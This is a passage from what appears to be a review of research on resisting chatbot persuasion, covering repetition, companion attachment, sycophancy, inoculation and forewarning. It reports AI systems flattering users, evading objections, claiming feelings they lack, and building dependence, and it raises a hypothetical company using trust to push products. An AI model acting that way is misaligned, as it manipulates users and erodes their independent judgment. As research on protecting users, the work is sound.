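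The conditions with a second AI agent are more informative about resistance. In one, the second agent played another target of the persuasion, but it kept raising doubts and never gave in. People who talked alongside it changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than those who faced the persuader alone. The agent may have supplied objections they hadn't thought of, or they may have followed its example.

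In two other conditions, the companion gave in at the third turn. People changed by 0.43 points more if they had first had five turns of small talk with it about a subject such as sleep or cleaning. The small talk contained no arguments about food, so the difference looks like an effect of rapport, though with a fellow listener rather than the persuader. Even with the small talk, people changed only about 0.27 points more than those with no companion, and that difference was not statistically significant.

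### Ten minutes of spoken conversation

Speech gives people less time to think than typing does, so their resistance might weaken faster. In *The AI's Poker Face*, most of the 616 British participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The conversations averaged about ten minutes and 16 turns. The researchers assigned the model one side, the opposite side or neither, and did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

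On an 11-point scale, the model moved people 0.96 points toward the view that feminism had not gone far enough when it was assigned to argue for that view, and 0.38 points in the other direction when it was assigned to argue that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned position, it moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

The model also argued differently for the two positions. When it defended "not far enough", it addressed the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed with it. When it defended "too far", it did so for only 25% of them, and it changed the subject in more than half of all conversations. People changed their views less when the model dodged their objections, which suggests that they were still responding to the substance after several minutes. But the two groups heard different positions, so this is not a clean test of scrutiny. People may have changed their views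 less because good arguments that feminism has gone too far are scarcer, or because they are reluctant to endorse the idea.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI as about equally persuasive in both cases. Their impressions depended more on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and affirm its user whether or not that is warranted. Users found a sycophantic AI more persuasive and more pleasant, but sycophancy was not associated with how far their opinions moved. That second result is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The estimate is compatible with a difference of about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole effect of arguing for "too far".

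The researchers measured opinions only before and after the conversation, so the study cannot show whether resistance declined during it. They also tracked wording from turn to turn and found that users' wording moved further from the opening of the conversation than the AI's did. But similar wording can express agreement or disagreement. Someone could count the objections at each turn in the transcripts, though any decline would still need to be explained.

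### Three reasons why agreement might grow

Suppose the woman's support for free buses rises with each of the chatbot's replies. Each reply may be giving her a new reason to agree, with the first covering traffic and the second covering people who cannot afford a car. If so, her support should level off once the chatbot runs out of new points.

Alternatively, she may feel pressure to be consistent. After writing "good point" about traffic, she would find it awkward to reject the whole idea. The same pressure can work against the chatbot. If she objects early, she has committed herself to the other side, much as Tomaino and Jung's participants strengthened their views by defending them.

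She may also be scrutinizing claims less, so that later ones persuade her whether they are good or bad. Only this explanation supports the view that absorption weakens resistance to persuasion. All three explanations predict rising agreement and fewer objections, but their predictions differ when the conversation changes.

| Explanation | The chatbot starts repeating itself | The user states no opinion early on | The chatbot switches sides |
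|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | Agreement levels off | Agreement rises as before | Strong new arguments move the user back, and weak ones barely do |
| Consistency pressure | Agreement may keep rising | Agreement rises less | The user resists even strong arguments |
| Reduced scrutiny | Agreement may keep rising | Agreement rises as before | Even weak arguments move the user back |

The argument-quality gap alone would not show whether people are scrutinising arguments less or trying to stay consistent, because a person who wants to be consistent may also accept weak arguments for the side she has already taken. Having the chatbot switch sides separates the two explanations, since a desire for consistency would then make her harder to persuade, while reduced scrutiny would make her easier to persuade.

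Sasaki and Inaba found that acceptance levelled off, which fits best with people being persuaded by the accumulating evidence, since the most relevant points probably came first. If each turn had further reduced scrutiny, acceptance should have kept rising, though five turns may be too few to show this. Strong pressure to stay consistent is also hard to reconcile with the results of Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations. People readily dropped beliefs that a chatbot had just strengthened, although learning of the deception gave them an easy excuse to do so.

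## Do weeks of contact and attachment add to influence?

In Sasaki and Inaba's dialogues, acceptance of a chatbot's case levelled off within five turns. But someone who returns to the same assistant every day hears the case again and may grow fond of the assistant. Either the repetition or the attachment could add to the assistant's influence. Most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months, and regular reminders might have preserved more of it. Suppose the woman planning her move talks to the chatbot every evening for a month, and it often returns to the subject of free buses.

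### Hearing the same case again

Cacioppo and Petty (1979) report two experiments with students in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*. In the second (summarized in *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*), 193 participants heard a recorded, well-argued case for more university funding one, three or five times in a row. Some heard that the extra funding would not affect tuition fees, and others that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. All of them then rated their agreement and had three minutes to list their thoughts.

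Students' agreement rose with repetition and then fell, whichever version they heard. They listed fewer objections after three hearings than after one, but more again after five. Thoughts unrelated to the topic kept increasing. The number of arguments students could recall had almost no relationship to how much they agreed, so they weren't persuaded simply by learning the message better.

Cacioppo and Petty give separate explanations for why repeating a message first increases agreement and then reduces it. A few repetitions give listeners more chances to think the arguments through, which helps good arguments. After too many, listeners become bored or feel pressured, and they start looking for objections.

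Objections could drop early because people lower their guard, or because they think harder about arguments that are good. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing weak arguments as well as strong ones, and experiments that used both reached opposite conclusions. Cacioppo and Petty found in 1989 that repetition made people more analytical. In 2001, Teresa Garcia-Marques and Diane Mackie used a message against government controls on industry to limit acid rain, and found that repetition made people less analytical.

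Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, suspected that the difference depended on how much the topic mattered to people, so they varied this in a new experiment. Repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when the topic was personally relevant, and narrowed it when it wasn't.

A likely reason for the narrowing is that familiar statements feel true. In the three studies in *The impact of repetition-induced familiarity on agreement with weak and strong arguments*, people read persuasive arguments once or twice. When they gave the content little thought, a second reading made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive.

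The effect of hearing the bus figure again may depend on why the woman cares about it. If she is deciding whether to sell her car, a third mention gives her another chance to ask where the number came from. If it is only a remark about national transport policy, the third mention may make it sound more familiar, and so more believable, even if she isn't absorbed in the conversation. Repetition could also change her idea of what other people think. Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that an opinion seems more widely shared when people hear it several times, even when the same person keeps repeating it.

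In Cacioppo and Petty's study, students heard the same recording several times in one sitting. A chatbot can reword a point and repeat it a day later, and both the new wording and the gap should delay boredom. But rewording should also make the point feel less familiar, since repetition increases belief most when the words are exactly the same. With daily rewording, agreement should therefore rise more slowly and fall later.

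Unlike a repeated argument, a new one can give the user a further reason to agree. If the chatbot offers a new argument every evening, agreement could keep rising until the good ones run out. Direct evidence on variation was slow to come even in advertising, where campaigns depend on repeated exposure. Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990) noted that many studies had examined repeated exposure to the same advertisement, but relatively few had examined the effects of varying it.

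People's existing opinions also matter. So and Song (2023) repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about limiting climate change. Repetition can make a message easier to take in, but it can also make people tired of it. Which effect was stronger depended on whether people already favoured the message, and repeated exposure increased persuasion among those who did. Daily chats may therefore be better at strengthening opinions people already hold than at reversing them. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues barely tests this, because the average participant had only about one conversation in which the assistant argued its side.

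### Growing agreement with an accurate assistant

Conversations about judging claims make it easier to examine whether users become more agreeable over weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for a month. Each person took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. They first judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer. After judging those items again, they judged new ones alone.

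The researchers had another language model list phrases typical of agreement, such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", and of independent thinking, such as "I think" and "maybe". They then counted these phrases in the transcripts. By this measure, users' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, while independent thinking did not change reliably (6.3% to 7.2%).

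Phrase counts are a crude measure, since "I think you're right" contains a phrase from each of the two lists. A third list is closer to counterarguing because it includes challenges such as "how do you know" and "are you sure". The figure for this list was 12.8% in the first session, 17.7% in the second and 15.6% in the third. People questioned the AI at least as often at the end of the month as at the beginning, although Rani and colleagues describe a gradual shift to "uncritical acceptance".

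Meanwhile, the AI's questions to users fell from 36.0% to 25.7% by the same kind of count, and phrases expressing its own analysis became more common. Fewer questions and more conclusions give users more to agree with, so this change may explain some of the growth in agreement.

The assistant was also reliable. Before the study, the researchers removed the six of 55 news items that it had classified wrongly. During the study, people who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who began with the right one kept it in 99%. After two sessions like this, it is reasonable to accept the assistant's advice more readily. To show that people had become less vigilant, the researchers would have had to make the assistant argue for some wrong answers and find that people caught fewer of these errors in the last session than in the first.

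The results for unaided judgment are more worrying. When people judged new items alone after talking to the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, while accuracy on real items stayed about the same. If people had only become readier to answer "real", they would have classified more of the real items correctly, so they seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake.

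It is less clear that the AI caused this, or that the loss lasted. Before people talked to the AI in the last session, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or briefly dependent on the AI, just after using it. The researchers also used different news items in each session, and those in the later sessions may have been harder. And because everyone used the AI, there was no comparison group to show whether people would have done as badly after a month of the same task without it.

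AI systems may be able to preserve people's judgment by asking guiding questions. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own after the AI had asked such questions (a correlation of .29), although they did slightly worse while it was helping them. But the researchers looked at about twenty conversational strategies, so a few correlations of this size would be likely by chance.

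Participants' own accounts varied widely. The researchers placed 14 of the 67 in a group that grew dependent on the AI and eight in a group that grew more sceptical of it. But the two groups were not clearly separate. The researchers illustrate both with the same participant's comment that they had been "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot checked the facts.

### Four weekly debates

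In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected many more conversations about opinions over a similar period. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four models, and the model and topic stayed the same throughout. Every conversation had ten turns. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity connected with the topic.

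Carrillo and colleagues present this as a dataset for research on persuasion over time, so its main value lies in what others may find in it. Researchers could use its 30,800 turns of text to compare how often people object in the first week and the fourth, or at the second turn and the ninth.

However, a decline in objections would be hard to interpret. No group went without AI, so opinions could have changed over the four weeks for reasons unrelated to the conversations. People's ratings of how much they changed their minds are also ambiguous. A falling rating could mean that someone had become more resistant, or that they were fully persuaded in the first week and had little left to change in the second.

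The researchers also kept only participants who finished all four conversations. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 did so, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. People who found the AI pushy or tiresome could have left early, and they may have been the ones who argued most. Low resistance among those who remained could partly reflect who was willing to come back.

The platform also encouraged resistance. Users' opening messages had to contain at least 50 words, and three cards on the screen suggested challenging the AI by asking for more detail, giving a counterargument, or questioning its certainty. Hidden instructions told the AI to point out fallacies in the user's first message and never to let the user change the subject. These features make for livelier debates than most people have with a chatbot, and probably more objections. But the cards stayed the same for all four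 weeks, so a steady decline in objections would suggest weakening resistance, though users might also have stopped reading the cards.

### Attachment to a companion

People who feel close to a chatbot might hesitate to contradict it, or trust it too much to check what it writes. There is good evidence that such closeness develops, but far less that it makes people easier to persuade.

In the largest trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion and confided in the user, while the relationship-avoiding versions were cold and formal. About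 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about politics.

People who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot felt better understood than those who used a relationship-avoiding one, by 10.3 points out of 100, and sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points. They also found their chatbot more engaging, but this gap shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

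These trends lead to conflicting predictions about persuasion. If people agree with a chatbot because they like it, as Chaiken's less involved students agreed with a likeable administrator, its influence should shrink as they come to like it less. But its influence should grow if they agree because they don't want to damage their relationship with it.

Kirk and colleagues gathered data that could show which of these possibilities is correct. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and people rated their support before and after. The researchers leave the results on influence to a separate paper.

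One reported result is close to persuasion. After a month with a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot, people were more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. A single conversation had no clear effect on this belief a month later. So weeks of contact can change an opinion that one conversation does not clearly change. But the chatbot claimed to have feelings and experiences, which was itself misleading evidence that it was conscious. Believing more in AI consciousness after twenty such conversations is different from accepting the chatbot's views on an unrelated subject, such as bus fares.

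Relationship-seeking versions also slightly increased reliance, by 2.7 points. This measure combined wanting to consult the chatbot between sessions with having used its information or followed its advice. Talking about personal matters rather than politics increased reliance more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. Following advice is a form of influence, but the measure does not separate good advice from bad.

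Two smaller studies also followed people for weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, an AI companion, or played word games. Replika had no clear overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. This could mean that bonds form quickly, or that people bring their expectations of one chatbot to the next.

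| Trial | Contact | Comparison | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Colder versions of the same model, and a separate group with a single session | Measured, but results left to a separate paper |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | Not measured |
| Hwang and colleagues | One chat a week for four weeks | Participants' views of their own companions | Not measured |

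So far, attachment is only a possible pathway to influence, and experiments on friendliness give mixed evidence for it. In Sasaki and Inaba's study, small talk with a fellow listener made people more likely to agree after that listener did. But *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which measured how an assistant changed people's confidence in experts, found that the assistant was less persuasive when it was only warm or only tailored its replies to the user's situation. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as one that did neither. These results don't rule out an effect of attachment, which takes longer to develop than a first impression of warmth.

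Kirk and colleagues also found that their model's score on a standard measure of sycophancy rose from 37% at the most relationship-avoiding setting to 89% at the most relationship-seeking one. The trials used a somewhat narrower range of settings. A companion designed to win affection may therefore be a poor persuader in practice, because it mostly agrees with what its user already thinks.

### An assistant that agrees

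An assistant that agrees with its user has no resistance to overcome, but it can still do harm by making a mistaken belief harder to give up. The usual measures can miss this harm because they detect yielding to a bad argument as a change in a person's answer between the first survey and the last. A person whose belief has become entrenched gives the same answer both times, and so appears to have resisted persuasion.

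*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how entrenchment can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. The assistant in this account invents nothing. It picks examples that are typical of what the user believes instead of examples that are typical of the world. By the ordinary rules of probability, each example changes the odds of the user's belief against a rival belief:

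new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the user is right ÷ chance of the example if the rival is right).

Suppose the woman suspects that free buses reduce traffic in nine cities out of ten, and the true figure is five out of ten. She starts out thinking that the two figures are equally likely. An assistant that picks cities to match her belief will probably begin with four successes in a row. Each success multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, so after four she is about 91% sure. A fair sample would more likely have contained two successes and two failures. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, so that sample would have left her only about 11% sure.

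Checking the four cities would not help her, because traffic did fall in all of them. Her mistake is treating them as a fair sample, and to catch it she would have to ask which cities the assistant had left out. Checking each claim therefore gives little protection against this kind of sycophancy.

In one experiment from the same work, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers with an AI's help. Among the 105 who used a standard GPT model that had not been instructed to flatter them, confidence in their own answer rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

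If three rounds can have this effect, three weeks might have a much larger one. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that long exposure to sycophancy makes people overconfident, less inclined to reflect and emotionally dependent. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested part of this prediction in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group talked to no assistant. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

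People's certainty about their own view stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, so overconfidence did not build up. Those with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than those with the neutral one. They were also no less humble about what they knew and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

This seems to conflict with earlier research, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a single sycophantic conversation left people with more extreme political views or less willing to consider their own part in a quarrel. The choice of comparison may explain some of the difference. Much of the apparent effect of flattery in other studies could come from a lack of disagreement, and Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral assistant's replies but did not make it object.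 In their separate test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did. Politics may also differ from personal problems, since people often have a political side to defend.

The results better supported the prediction about dependence. Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the assistant grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

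That last result doesn't necessarily show growing influence. The sycophantic assistant mostly endorsed what people were already considering, so acting on its advice often meant doing what they already wanted to do. For example, a woman who hopes to move and hears every evening that moving is a good idea may sign a lease sooner without having changed her mind.

The trust could still affect persuasion later. A company could have an assistant agree with users for months, then promote a product or policy once they valued its advice. Each assistant in the trial kept one style for all three weeks, so it is unknown whether people who felt understood would have argued back less if the assistant had started disagreeing with them.

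## What forewarning and inoculation research found

Forewarning and inoculation are two ways to prepare users for an assistant that might one day start arguing for something. Forewarning means telling people before a message that someone will try to persuade them, or what the argument will be. For example, someone could tell the woman planning her move that her chatbot will make a case for free buses. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened attack on a belief, together with its refutation, so that they resist a stronger attack later. In her case, someone could teach her replies to the chatbot's arguments before she opens the chat.

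The three views lead to different predictions about such preparation. If absorption weakens resistance by using up attention, a defence that requires attention should fail late in a long conversation. If chatbots persuade by informing, prepared replies should protect her, but a warning alone should do little because it gives her no information about buses. Evidence about preparation matters less for the third view, which is that everyday use seldom produces anything to defend against.

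### How inoculation should work

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the social psychologist William McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding objections to them. They stay confident but get no practice at defending their beliefs, so a strong attack they cannot avoid greatly weakens those beliefs. McGuire compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment. Exposure to a weakened virus can prepare such a person for the real one.

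Inoculation begins with a threat, when people learn that a belief they took for granted is open to attack. This gives them a reason to defend it. They then encounter a weakened attack, usually one or two brief objections, along with a refutation of each. Finally, they practice defending the belief by looking for further support and thinking of their own replies.

Suppose the woman believes that she will need a car. A friend mentions the claim that traffic falls by half where buses are free, then explains that those cities also raised their parking charges. If the chatbot later repeats the claim, she can answer it. If it cites a different statistic, she can answer only if the friend's example has led her to routinely ask what a figure leaves out. Refuting a claim in advance prepares people for that claim, but they need practice in questioning evidence to resist claims that nobody anticipated.

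### Four beliefs that nobody questioned

McGuire tested the theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four health beliefs that nearly all of them accepted. Three were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, brush their teeth after every meal if possible, and see a doctor at least once a year. The fourth was that penicillin had almost always been of great benefit. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing about the issue.

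The sessions lasted two hours, and the students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the main point of each paragraph. An attack contained two detailed objections to a belief, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. A supportive defence contained two reasons for the belief, such as that check-ups catch illness early. A refutational defence contained two objections and a long explanation of why they were mistaken.

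An attack with no defence lowered belief by 2.5 points, to 9.94. The table shows belief after an attack when students had read a defence first.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted objections | Attack uses new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone prevented nearly nine-tenths of the damage from the objections it covered, but almost none from new ones. Supportive reasons alone did not reliably help, but combining them with refutation prevented about half the damage from new objections. McGuire argued that the refutation showed students their belief was vulnerable, which made them take the supporting reasons seriously.

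How sure the students felt about a belief poorly predicted how well they would resist an attack on it. Without an attack, those who read only supportive reasons had the strongest belief of any group, at 13.48, but these reasons gave them little protection when an attack came. Without an attack, those who read only a refutation scored 11.30, no higher than if they had read nothing.

A defence also worked about as well after the attack as before it. When students read the refutation after the attack, their belief ended at 12.31. This fits Costello and colleagues' later finding that a corrective conversation could undo a misleading chatbot's effect.

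But these scores measure how firmly people keep a belief, whether or not it is justified. Doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for everyone, so the students who kept believing in them were resisting a conclusion that turned out to be sound. McGuire told the students afterwards that all the passages were propaganda and had not necessarily been written with regard for the evidence. An unsound refutation can presumably protect a mistaken belief in the same way.

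### Protection against new arguments

Refuting some objections in advance does not protect people against new ones. This would be a serious weakness against a chatbot that makes dozens of claims in one conversation, since nobody could refute them all beforehand.

However, two earlier experiments that McGuire cites found that refutation did protect people against new objections. The attack came two days after the defence in one and a week after it in the other, whereas in the 1961 experiment it followed immediately. McGuire suggested that people need time to build up support for a belief they have never had to defend. If so, protection against new objections should grow at first and then fade as the motivation to build support wears off. His 1962 experiment on persistence varied the interval and found this pattern. Protection was greater after two days than immediately, but had fallen again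 after a week.

Later research supported the wider protection more than McGuire's explanation. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculation increased resistance by 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment, and by 0.22 compared with supportive messages. It worked about equally well against arguments the treatment had refuted and against new ones. But neither a greater sense of threat nor greater involvement in the topic significantly increased resistance, and protection did not rise and then fall over time.

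McGuire expected protection to spread because of threat, practice and delay. If it spreads without them, people may be applying what they learned from one refutation to similar arguments. The woman could ask about parking charges whenever someone cites a city with free buses, without feeling that anyone has threatened her beliefs.

### Warnings without arguments

Unlike inoculation, forewarning alerts people to a persuasion attempt without refuting its arguments. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) combined the experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses. One covered attitudes measured after the warning but before the message, and the other attitudes measured after the message.

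After receiving the message, people who had been warned had moved less toward its position than people who had not, by 0.38 standard deviations across 17 comparisons. The content of the warning made little difference. The effect was 0.45 when people learned only that someone intended to persuade them, and 0.42 when they learned the topic and position but not the intent. This counts against the idea that a warning should do little unless it contains information about the issue.

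Warnings weakened messages but did not cancel them. In seven studies that included a group with neither warning nor message, people who received both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's side than that group. In one of the seven, *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* (Hass and Grady, 1975), the message moved warned participants by 0.78 standard deviations and unwarned participants by about 0.41 more. The warning therefore removed roughly a third of the effect, but that comparison included only 58 people, so the true share could be quite different.

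The best explanation is that people use a warning to prepare. In two experiments, Petty and Cacioppo (1977) warned students about a message they would disagree with and had them list their thoughts while they waited. Warned students wrote down objections to the coming message and reasons for their own view, which psychologists call anticipatory counterarguing. After the message, they were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than students who had heard no message. The listing task may explain some of this effect, because it makes people think about the issue when they otherwise might not have.

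People also need a reason to prepare. Six experiments varied how much the issue affected participants, for example by telling students that a new university policy would start soon or only years later. A warning increased resistance by 0.92 standard deviations when the stakes were high and by 0.01 when they were low. A warning might therefore do nothing to protect the woman from a passing remark about national transport policy.

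This is still evidence about resistance rather than scrutiny. Wood and Quinn found that the effect of a warning did not differ significantly between messages with strong arguments and messages with weak ones. They describe warned people as thinking hard, but with a bias toward defending what they already believe. If that is right, a warning reduces the average shift in opinion without widening the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, and the woman would reject a correct figure about buses as readily as a false one. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing a few studies that also differed in other ways.

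### Agreeing before the message arrives

A warning can also move people toward the persuader's position. In 20 studies that measured attitudes before the message arrived, warned people were 0.37 standard deviations closer to its position than unwarned people. The shift was 0.41 standard deviations in studies on topics that did not much affect participants. In the one study on a topic that affected participants more, warned people moved away from the message's position.

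Wood and Quinn think people do this to protect their self-image. Someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by changing their mind beforehand. In line with this, the shift was 0.71 when the warning named an expert as the source and close to zero when it named a peer. When the experimenters announced that the message was cancelled, attitudes mostly went back to where they had been.

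The size of the effect is uncertain. In three experiments that varied the stakes directly, people with little at stake moved 0.07 standard deviations toward the message, which is indistinguishable from no change, while those with a lot at stake moved 0.31 away from it. In two of the three, participants listed their thoughts before giving their opinions, which seems to prevent this kind of agreement, so 0.07 may be too low.

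Agreeing with a message in advance appears to take very little thought. In two studies, participants did a distracting task after the warning and still moved 0.60 standard deviations toward the coming message. However, the next experiments suggest that distraction after a warning can remove the resistance that the warning would otherwise produce.

However, the agreement may not last long enough to matter. In a 1965 experiment by McGuire and Susan Millman, warned participants shifted by 0.24 standard deviations before they read the message, but after reading it they held the same views as participants who had not been warned. The effect in a chat is harder to predict, because the case for free buses might arrive in pieces over an evening and the woman could not tell when it was complete.

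### Distraction after a warning

If a warning works by giving people time to prepare, keeping them busy in the meantime should cancel its effect. Three experiments tested this by having some participants do an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Two were by Chen, Reardon and colleagues (1992) and one was by Romero, Agnew and Insko (1996). The table shows, in standard deviations, how warned participants differed from people who received the same message without a warning. Negative numbers mean the warned participants were less persuaded.

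| Experiment | Warning alone | Warning, then a distracting task |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Reardon and colleagues, experiment 1 | −1.50 | 0.56 |
| Chen, Reardon and colleagues, experiment 2 | −1.57 | 0.12 |
| Romero and colleagues | −0.69 | 0.06 |

The distracting task removed the benefit of the warning in all three experiments, and none of the numbers in the last column differs reliably from zero. In the first two experiments, the effects of a warning alone are suspiciously large, about four times the average for such studies. The groups were also small, with only 20 and 40 people. The third experiment found the same pattern with a more ordinary effect.

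Wood and Quinn also combined three experiments in which participants spent a minute or two on a questionnaire after the warning and heard the message five to ten minutes after the warning. The separate results differed widely, so the average effect of 0.05 does not show that distraction cancelled the warning. In a 1968 experiment by Robert Apsler and David Sears, warned participants were more persuaded, by 0.41 standard deviations. In Hass and Grady's experiment they were less persuaded, by 0.76, so the questionnaire had not weakened the warning.

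In the remaining experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Sears (1965) warned high-school students about an appeal to limit teenage driving. Students who filled in the questionnaire and then waited ended up 0.09 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than students who had heard no appeal. Among students who did neither, the difference was 0.16. The appeal had little effect in either case, and because the comparison is with students who heard no appeal, these figures don't measure how much persuasion the warning prevented.

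Hass and Grady's result makes sense if the harm comes from losing time to think. Their participants had several free minutes after the questionnaire. In three experiments on issues that affected the participants, including this one, a wait of two to ten minutes before the message increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations compared with no wait. A short interruption may do little damage if people can then go back to preparing, which they can't do if a task fills the whole wait.

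If the woman saw a notice at the start of her chat, she would spend the two hours before the persuasive message discussing flats and school places, with no particular reason to think about buses. No experiment in the meta-analyses closely resembles this situation, because Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the message.

Inoculation might hold up better under distraction because it gives people a reply, so they don't have to compose one. In Tetlock's experiment on cultural truisms, where the distraction came during the attack, participants who had first read a refutation accepted less of the attack and held on to their belief more firmly. But distraction had no effect on anyone in that experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether inoculation can withstand a distraction that works.

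### Fading and boosters

People who use a chatbot for months can also forget what an inoculation taught them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed up three kinds of inoculation.

In one experiment, participants estimated what share of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among people with no preparation, but rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among those who had read an inoculation message just before the petition. Since this second group's estimates rose, the message had persuaded them as well as protected them from the petition, which fits the view that much of inoculation's effect comes from the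 information it provides.

Another experiment used *Bad News*, a game in which players spread weak and humorous misinformation to learn six common techniques. The other three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants also received a booster about nine days after the inoculation. The table gives the difference from a control group in standard deviations. The video figures come from the last video experiment, and the booster shown is the one that worked best.

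| Inoculation | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not reliable) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks, roughly as people forget other things they have learned. The results for video are less consistent. The video's effect was still reliable after 29 days in this experiment, but Maertens and colleagues also write that the videos' effects lost significance within two weeks.

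The researchers see this early decline as evidence against the old idea that protection grows in the first days. The text experiment doesn't quite test McGuire's version of that idea, because he expected protection to grow only against arguments that had not been refuted, and the experiment used the claim that the message had rebutted. The game is a better test because players judged posts they had not seen in it, and their protection also shrank.

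Maertens and colleagues conclude that protection lasts as long as people remember the content of the inoculation, and that motivation matters less. The video boosters are the most direct evidence for this. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with a booster that reminded people how to spot manipulative language. It was 0.26 with a booster that only reminded them of the danger, hardly more than the 0.23 with no booster, and that reminder did not make people feel more motivated to defend themselves. A notice that tells users to be careful may therefore add little if it doesn't remind them what to look for.

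But memory cannot be the whole explanation. Showing people the original video again improved their memory at least as much as the memory booster did, yet the effect was then only 0.25. The figure of 0.44 is also larger than the effect immediately after the first viewing, which suggests that chance inflated it. For the text, the difference between one reading and two was not statistically reliable.

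The video experiments come closer than the older studies to measuring scrutiny. Participants rated both manipulative and neutral posts and were scored on the difference between their ratings, so distrusting everything could not raise their scores. Inoculation can apparently make people better at telling some bad messages from acceptable ones. But these participants learned to notice emotional language, which would be absent if a chatbot mentioned, in a calm and friendly tone, that traffic fell by half in cities with free buses.

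## Do warnings work against persuasive chatbots?

Most of the classic experiments on forewarning used a single speech or text. Since late 2025, researchers have also tested warnings against chatbots, and the results range from no effect to a reduction in persuasion of more than three-quarters. Much of the difference seems to depend on what new information the warning gives people.

### An AI label and a disclosed purpose

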